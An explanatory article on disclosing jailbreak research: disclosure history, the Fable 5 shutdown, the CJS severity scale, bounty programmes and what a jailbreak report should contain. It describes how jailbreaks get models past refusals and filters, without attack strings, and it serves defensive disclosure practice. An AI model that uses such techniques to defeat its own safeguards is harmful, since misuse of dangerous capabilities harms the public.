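# When and how to publish attacks on AI safeguards: reporting, announcing and releasing jailbreak research

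## What an attack paper is and why its timing matters

An attack paper is a research paper that reports a method for defeating an AI model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on what users type and what the model produces, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its safeguards are supposed to block.

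Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant and has trained it never to give away the recipe for the house cake. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the recipe, but then somebody finds a passage of text that, when added to the same question, gets the assistant to reveal it. The passage is a jailbreak, and its exact wording is the attack string. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for the cake recipe, and universal if it also gets the assistant to reveal the supplier prices, the staff rota and whatever else the bakery wanted to keep private. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes much the same distinction. Its historical example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a text from the early days of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any question.

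Developers most want to block requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In these areas, anyone who can reproduce an attack paper's result can also misuse it. Publishing the paper before the developer has acted gives readers a method that still works. But if the researcher holds it back, the public goes on trusting safeguards that have failed, and anyone who found the same jailbreak independently goes on using it.

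### Who gains and who loses

| Party | If the finding comes out early | If it comes out late, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Gets credit and priority; may take the blame for misuse | Has time to check the result; may lose priority to a rival |
| Developer of the model | Faces bad publicity, and perhaps attacks, before a fix is ready | Has time to build a fix; feels less pressure to build one |
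| Other affected developers | Learn of the flaw at the same moment as attackers | May never learn of it |
| Users and the public | Can judge how far to trust the model; face more misuse in the meantime | Rely on safeguards that do not hold |
| Governments | Can act on evidence that anyone can check | Depend on what the finder or the developer tells them privately |
| Attackers | Get a working method for nothing | Must find their own; those who already have one keep it |

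The developer's interests are the most disputed of these. A company wants a secure model, so it has reason to welcome reports, but it also likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this leads companies to understate the severity of what outsiders find. They suspect that fear of lawsuits has the same effect, since a written record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Both are interested parties, because they have found universal jailbreaks themselves or lead people who do (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments). They have little more than inference about companies' motives, but they give at least one concrete example of how a company responded to a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal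 jailbreak to xAI, which makes the Grok models, at the address it gives for such reports, and received only an automated reply.

Attackers do not depend on academic papers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also cite research by one of the two that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. That finding could support either publishing less, because published techniques get reused, or worrying less about any single paper, because many techniques are already public.

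Governments joined the list of parties in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Fable 5 was still offline when CNAS published its account on 26 June. Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had only verbal evidence, while the administration said that a highly credible partner had reported it. Outsiders had no paper they could use to check either statement.

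### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and silence

Software security researchers had this argument decades earlier, and AI researchers have adopted their terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets an attacker do something the product should not allow, and the vendor is the company that makes the product.

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes every detail at once and gives the vendor less than a day's warning, or none. Supporters say that potential victims should know as much as attackers do, and that secrecy lets vendors put off repairs. The opposite course is to stay silent, which protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a guide from CERT/CC, the oldest coordinator of software vulnerability reports, notes that vendors sometimes prefer silence and that some enforce it with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which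 forbid researchers to reveal findings without permission.

Coordinated disclosure is the compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the two agree on a date, and they publish together, typically holding back some technical details. The embargo is the period in which everyone involved keeps the details private. CERT/CC considers coordinated disclosure the best balance between the public's interest in knowing and the danger of telling attackers first. It also acknowledges that the process may end in full disclosure if the parties cannot agree on a date. That possibility gives the finder some bargaining power, which a researcher gives up by signing an open-ended NDA.

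The compromise took a long time to settle. Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. Some people were dissatisfied with the result, and in 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list that published flaws regardless of how the vendor responded. Vendors in turn complained that they had no chance to respond. In June 2000 a pseudonymous researcher, rain forest puppy, answered them in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* with a set of personal rules for future disclosures. According to *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a timeline of disclosure practice, the second version gave vendors five working days to reply but set no deadline for a patch.

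In autumn 2000, CERT/CC told Bugtraq's readers that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It could publish earlier or later in circumstances such as active exploitation. ZDNet UK reported that the centre would still not publish code for exploiting the flaws (*CERT to disclose software flaws*, 2000). When to publish and how much to publish have therefore been separate decisions since fixed deadlines began, and they still are for attack papers.

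Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, followed in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. Early the next year, Google (2015) counted 154 Project Zero bugs that vendors had fixed, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the 73 filed and fixed since the start of October 2014, the share was 95%. Google concluded that deadlines appeared to be working. The figures are weaker than they look because they leave out bugs that vendors had not fixed, and even a bug filed in October had little time to miss its deadline, be fixed and still be counted. They do show that 90 days was enough for most of the fixes that vendors completed. The general approach is now official advice from American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, which published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) in July 2026.

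### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw, that the finder can tell who that is, and that the fix will last. These assumptions are all less reliable for jailbreaks.

A typical software vulnerability comes from an error in the code and is fixed by correcting the code. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that repairing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that it can be hard to say whether there is a flaw at all. In their example, a spam filter is expected to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter matters a great deal. Likewise, a jailbreak report is a finding if it describes a method that produces bad answers on demand,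 while a single bad answer may be an ordinary error.

CNAS argues that all models are vulnerable in principle, because a model learns from examples where to refuse and no set of examples marks that boundary perfectly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and they reject Google's position that such repairs take long-term effort. Their view conflicts with CNAS's less than it seems to, since a developer can block one jailbreak, or a whole family of them, and still have a model that the next researcher will break. Some fixes also go beyond patching. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture after work with government testers turned up a severe universal jailbreak. This range of fixes makes a publication date hard to plan, because "after the fix" could mean after the developer has blocked one attack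 string, blocked the method, or rebuilt the system.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, because the same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Software has a similar problem when many products share a faulty component, but that component at least has a maker. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) describes a weakness common to all classifiers trained by one standard technique, and raises the question of who could be expected to repair it. The technique's inventors do not run the affected systems, and nobody has a list of the people who do. With commercial chatbots the list is shorter, but the person who discovers a shared flaw still has to notify each developer separately, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. A partial exception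 is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws, including jailbreaks (*FMF Information Sharing*). Companies outside the forum do not benefit. An embargo that covers one developer therefore leaves the rest exposed on publication day, but each developer added to the embargo is another place from which the details can leak.

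A fix may also fail to carry over to the next model, though the evidence for this is indirect. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 a defence that had withstood universal jailbreaks through more than 1,700 hours of testing, although testers still found narrower ones. In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack on closed models. In April AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in June Fable 5 had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours of its release. These results show that a defence's success on one model is weak evidence that its successors will be secure. They do not prove that an old jailbreak started working again, because the models were different and the attacks quite possibly were too. Cattell and colleagues point out that papers on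 such attacks are also hard to check, because users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed.

However, when a model is hosted only on the developer's servers, a repair reaches every user as soon as the developer switches it on, whereas ordinary software stays vulnerable until each customer installs the patch. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, cannot be repaired this way. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and the owners of those copies can retrain them as they please. An embargo on an attack against such a model gives companies that build services on it time to add their own filters, but it cannot end with a repair that reaches everyone.

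These differences may not be fundamental. Software security also deals with shared components, incomplete patches and devices that nobody updates, so it is reasonable to start from its disclosure rules and adjust them. Many AI companies have not yet done this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

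### From discovery to code

In the most orderly case, a researcher discovers a jailbreak and reports it privately to the developer. The researcher may then make an advance announcement, a public statement that the attack exists, before any paper is available. After the developer puts a fix in place, the researcher posts a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on arXiv. A conference or journal may publish the peer-reviewed version months later, and the researcher may release the code at some point. Releasing parts of a finding on different dates or to different audiences is called staged release.

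Few of these steps are compulsory, and almost any of them can happen in a different order. The DAN prompt was in public use long before Xinyue Shen and colleagues published their 2024 study of jailbreak prompts in circulation, so there was no secret left to keep. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks still appear first on social media, which they attribute partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find. The Fable 5 jailbreak reached the US government, and then the newspapers, without a preprint. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI stalled at the second step.

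Researchers can also deliberately announce a flaw well before it is fixed. Since July 2025, under a trial policy introduced in Willis (2025), Project Zero has told the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The policy keeps the 90-day deadline for the details. The early notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025), but it does not describe the flaw.

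## Judging how severe a jailbreak is before deciding when to publish

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off that Friday night. In those four days, three outside parties claimed to have got past its safeguards, and Anthropic, the US government and independent security experts disagreed about how serious this was. Anyone deciding when to publish an attack paper also has to judge how serious the jailbreak is, because one that speeds up expert hackers needs far more secrecy than one that unlocks nothing of value.

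According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters checked each conversation. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

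Soon after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed this in a reply to SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate filters. The screenshots could not settle the dispute, but Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reported the bypass as fact and did not mention Anthropic's objection.

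Xander Davies, who leads the red team (the in-house attackers) at the UK AI Security Institute, also described his team's results on release day. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that, after finding a jailbreak for single exchanges, the team tested for two more days and could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The institute must have done this work before the launch, since Davies posted on launch day. Three days later, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would think the model much less secure than someone who read only the second.

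Fable 5 was taken offline over a finding that was never made public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared its researchers' report on a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. At 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. The formal order arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

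The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a directive to one company to obtain a licence before any export. Letting a foreign national use the models counted as an export, even if that person worked at Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut everyone out. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

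On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter that ended the episode and reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

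### What each side says about the Amazon report

The fullest account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was in question. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work.

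That last description fits badly with the list of blocked uses Anthropic published a few days later, which includes exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable 5's filters are supposed to stop. The company can reply that an exploit any small model can write is of little use to an attacker. If so, the finding was harmless because the output was easy to get elsewhere, even though the safeguard failed.

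Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It doesn't say how many attempts that percentage is based on, and the figure covers only that technique. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it concerns the safeguards in general. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that.

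Anthropic gave a copy of the report to an outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic is not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers behind the report used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Finding known flaws is weak evidence of a model's skill, because its training data may have described them. Planted flaws are a better test, but how much better depends on how well the researchers hid them.

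Moussouris considered the behaviour ordinary defensive use and argued that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic's new filter is partial evidence against her claim. But the filter also made the model worse in the way she predicted, since Anthropic admits that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. About 100 security professionals supported her in an open letter, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, arguing that other models, including Chinese ones, could already do the same kind of work. However, Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed, so the letter is evidence of what experts think of current models but provides little evidence about this jailbreak.

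The government has described its reasons only in outline. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports both this account and a claim by a source familiar with Anthropic that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute warning. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

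At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks, said such assessments happen at CAISI, and would not confirm that Amazon had played any part. Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. Amazon's decision to go to the White House is also harder to explain as rivalry because the company is a major investor in Anthropic.

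Anthropic and the government disagreed about how to measure the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic graded it by its output, a handful of flaws that weaker models could also find. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, so the government was worried about the capability behind the safeguard. Suppose a customer tricks the bakery's assistant into revealing an oven temperature that is printed in every cookbook. The owner has lost nothing, but the customer now knows that the assistant can be tricked, and the assistant still has the cake recipe. How worried the owner should be depends on whether the same trick would work on the recipe. As Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, the Amazon report contains no sign that the jailbreak would unlock the more dangerous capabilities behind the safeguard,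 but neither can rule out that a variation might.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In response, Anthropic outlined a proposed common scale on 30 June, when the controls ended, and within days published a fuller draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to write it. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the scorer asks | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
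|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to get from knowing the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
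| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve expertise, but of different kinds. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if its output would help a professional hacker, and high on ease of weaponization if using it takes no special skill with chatbots. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the two, so the capability gain is lower.

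The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields the kind of database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

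If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. A scorer may raise the calculated level, but nobody may lower it. Reasons to raise it include that one particular output is dangerous by itself, that the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other open findings, or that no repair is likely soon.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained an otherwise unknown way into a vast number of systems, and the jailbreak would score as severe. If a present-day model found the same flaw after a jailbreak, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak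 would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A jailbreak can become less severe before the paper describing it is published. One that gives attackers something unique in June may give them very little by the next spring if freely downloadable models have caught up. Researchers should therefore date their severity scores, and those who score a finding when they discover it should score it again before publishing.

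A drawback of the same rule is that, when the comparison is with other widely available models, a jailbreak of one developer's model looks less severe as competitors' models get stronger or their safeguards get weaker. If two companies release equally dangerous models with equally poor protection, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the other model already offers.

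The scale would have reduced the dispute over the Amazon report to one number. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. A government scorer who disagreed would have had to name something that Fable 5 did and the weaker models could not. Moussouris defended Anthropic partly by arguing that nobody could fix the behaviour, but the draft lists the absence of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a finding's level. It does not specify whether a scorer may raise the level once the scoring has stopped at zero.

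### The same finding before and after publication

Discoverability is the axis that a researcher controls, and an invented case shows how much it can affect severity. Suppose a university tester spends four months on a jailbreak of Model A. The jailbreak gets the model to find serious flaws in office-network software that other tools miss. It works for several types of flaw but doesn't help with the later stages of an attack. Anyone who knows the technique can usually make it work on the second try. The tester tells only the developer, who considers the tester trustworthy.

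| Axis | Tester keeps it confidential | Full paper is online, no fix yet |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 out of 4 | 3 out of 4 |
| Breadth | Middling | Middling |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |

Publishing the paper doesn't change the score for ease of weaponization, because the scorer already assumes that the attacker has the recipe. Discoverability rises from zero to its maximum on the day the paper appears, and the total rises by the same amount. If the total reaches a higher level, the jailbreak counts as several times as serious on Anthropic's scale, even though Model A hasn't changed.

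If the tester had waited until the developer blocked the technique, the jailbreak's capability gain on Model A would be zero. But if it also worked on a rival's Model B, and nobody had told the rival, the paper would describe a CJS-0 problem for the developer and a much more serious one for the rival. A paper that described the finding but left out the method could fall at the axis's intermediate step, which according to Mitchell is for techniques that can be found with standard red-team effort, because readers who know that a jailbreak exists, and roughly what it does, have less searching to do.

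A severity score can reasonably take publication into account, since an attack that everyone can copy is more dangerous than one that two people know about. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws, a vulnerability scores lower when nobody has exploited it and no exploit code is public. But CVSS keeps these facts, which can change, in a separate group of measures so that readers can tell them apart from the flaw's own properties. CJS combines both in one total, so a finding may look mild only because its finder has told few people about it.

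A severity score that rises once a jailbreak is public could reward the wrong behaviour. While the tester keeps the jailbreak private, its score is lower and the developer has less reason to hurry. If the tester then publishes in frustration, the score goes up, and the developer can cite the increase as proof that publishing was reckless. Testers can guard against this by giving the developer two scores at the start, one for the current severity and one for the severity once the details are public. The second is the better guide to how urgently the developer should act, because the details may come out without the tester's help.

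The draft is also ambiguous about jailbreaks that are easy to find but kept confidential. A technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the full discoverability score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The Amazon technique seems to fit both descriptions, since Moussouris considered it very simple and the report stayed private. The full score makes more sense in such a case, because someone else could easily find the same technique.

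### What the scale leaves out

The June episode is the best argument for a severity scale. Anthropic says that developers have no agreed way to decide which findings are most urgent and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, argues more generally that when a type of problem will never go away entirely, people need a common way to rank its instances. It cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If that is right, there will always be a jailbreak, so it is more useful to ask how severe the latest one is.

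Anthropic also bases some of its own responses on severity. It promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the worst class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it says it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Someone who reports a severe jailbreak to Anthropic can therefore expect it to tell the government. Security researchers can submit findings for grading through a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne.

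But the scale is still provisional. In late November 2026 Anthropic's page continued to call it an early draft. It also covers only cyber misuse, so a researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent cannot give the finding a CJS level at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a broader alternative from an organisation that takes in jailbreak reports from outside researchers. 0DIN now tests for drug synthesis, nerve agents and weaponized anthrax, among other things. Its score runs from 0 to 10:

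score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × dangerousness of the output)

Under the 0DIN formula, a jailbreak that works on the models of all five developers tested scores two points higher than one that works on a single developer's, if everything else is equal. CJS has no term for the number of developers affected, because its breadth axis counts tasks and targets. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to plan a publication date around several developers. But the 0DIN formula has no term for what weaker tools can already do, or for whether the technique is public, so a jailbreak gets the same score before and after the paper comes out.

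Resilient Cyber mainly objects that severity depends on where the model is used. CJS gives the same score to a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's production systems, though the possible harm is very different. Software security has had the same problem. According to the newsletter, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped requiring federal agencies to set repair deadlines by CVSS score, because the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. None of the four CJS axes records whether attackers are using a jailbreak either. If the suspicion about the Chinese-linked group had proved correct, it would have been the most important fact about the Amazon finding, but it could have affected the score only if a scorer chose to raise the level.

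Adding up the scores on the four axes can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak that gives attackers a small advantage but is public, broad and easy to use can score the same as one that gives experts a large advantage but is narrow and hard to find. The two call for different publication decisions, because secrecy provides most of the protection against a powerful technique that nobody else has found, but little once a technique is public. Researchers would do better to report the four scores separately and treat the overall level as a summary.

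### Developers grading their own products

In June, Anthropic itself judged every finding against Fable 5. It said that Pliny had not demonstrated a jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described everything disclosed to the company so far as either entirely benign or a minor finding that gave no Mythos-specific advantage. Anthropic was still judging findings against its own models after the scale appeared. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it reported that it had found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak. These judgments may all be correct, but they also suit the company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave had already argued that developers tend to understate what outsiders find.

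The floor rule protects less than it appears to. It stops a developer from lowering a level after the calculation, but the developer also supplies the numbers for the calculation, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine the level. That zero depends on which weaker models the developer chose for comparison, which tasks it set them and how hard it tried. The developer also decides whose confidentiality it trusts, and so which private findings get a zero for discoverability.

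There are still good reasons to involve developers. They can see from their logs whether anyone has used a technique, they know which layer of protection failed, and they can test thousands of variations in the time it takes an outsider to test ten. Anthropic also gave the Amazon report to an outside expert before the order came, which the scale does not require. The other possible graders in June had their own interests. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and people who find jailbreaks gain attention when a finding sounds serious.

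Resilient Cyber proposes handing the scale to an industry body, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks as well as problems such as poisoned training data. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

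Outsiders can check a capability-gain score only if they know what the jailbroken model produced, no matter who owns the scale. Only Moussouris could check the score for the Amazon report, because Anthropic had sent her a copy. Before reporting a jailbreak, a researcher can run the same tasks on weaker, freely available models and record the versions and dates. The researcher can also ask a security expert with no stake in the result whether the output would have saved them any work. If the developer then scores the capability gain as zero, the researcher and developer can compare tests.

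## Reporting the attack to the developers it affects

A developer's staff can act on a report only if they can make the jailbreak work themselves. As Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains, a model may answer the same input differently each time, even when the model and its settings stay the same. If staff try a reported prompt and the model refuses, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the jailbreak works only about once in a hundred tries.

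The reporter can remove much of this doubt by stating how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. OpenAI (2026) requires a related kind of attack, text that hijacks another person's AI agent, to work at least half the time to qualify for its public safety bounty.

### What the report should contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists what the company wants to know about a software vulnerability. The list includes its type and severity, its location, the steps to reproduce it, evidence such as screenshots, the likely impact and any suggested repair. Anthropic also wants one vulnerability per report and a note of any plans to publish. For jailbreaks it asks only for enough detail to replicate the problem, but the longer list is easy to adapt:

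- the model's exact name and version, the product and settings used, and the date and time of each test
- the attack string and the conversation around it
- the number of attempts and successes, and the kinds of request on which the jailbreak worked
- the results of the same tasks on weaker models, with one severity score for the present and one for after publication
- the other developers whose models are affected, and whether they already know
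- the date on which the reporter hopes to publish, and how much the paper will contain

Dates and times matter because a developer can change a hosted model without announcing it. They also help staff find the conversations in the company's logs, so the reporter may not have to send the dangerous answers. When Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI in October 2025, he included screenshots of harmful answers but redacted the evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon.

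Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists. This takes some judgement with a universal jailbreak, since researchers can only show that it is universal by trying it on many requests. Short extracts from answers on ten subjects are better proof than one complete set of weapons instructions, and they are less dangerous to store and send.

The first message doesn't have to include the attack string. If a developer offers only a general address, the reporter can describe the jailbreak's effect and ask for a named contact and a secure way to send the rest. Fewer people then see a working attack, but the developer starts the repair later, and a busy reader may dismiss a claim without proof.

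### Where each developer accepts jailbreak reports

Anthropic has separate reporting routes for biology, hacking and everything else. The biology route is a bounty. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with the current filters, along with a list of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Staff grade the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric, and Anthropic alone decides what earns a reward.

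OpenAI runs a similar bounty. In July 2026, it turned a temporary programme for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private one and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The permanent programme began with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tells participants when the scope changes. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering its moderation system. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for partial success.

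On their own bounty pages, the companies ask only for biology jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither company is likely to accept a jailbreak for chemical weapons under its bounty.

OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for ordinary software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That maximum is for exceptional critical findings, and other critical flaws in its main products earn a base payment of up to $30,000. A universal biological jailbreak therefore pays more than most critical software flaws but far less than the exceptional ones.

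Researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through its HackerOne programme. Quartz (2026) reported the plan when the export controls ended, and Anthropic opened the programme within days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that it pays nothing but that anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

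Some tricks are not worth submitting to Anthropic. The company does not count getting the model to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) as a valid submission, because it publishes those prompts itself. Its cyber filters also do not cover scams that involve no malware.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because of outside pressure, and that the difference has little to do with which risk is greater. The timing supports them, since the programme appeared just after the government shut the model down. But there are other possible reasons. Security researchers have decades of experience with coordinated disclosure and expect to publish, and a leaked biological jailbreak might do harm that no later patch could undo.

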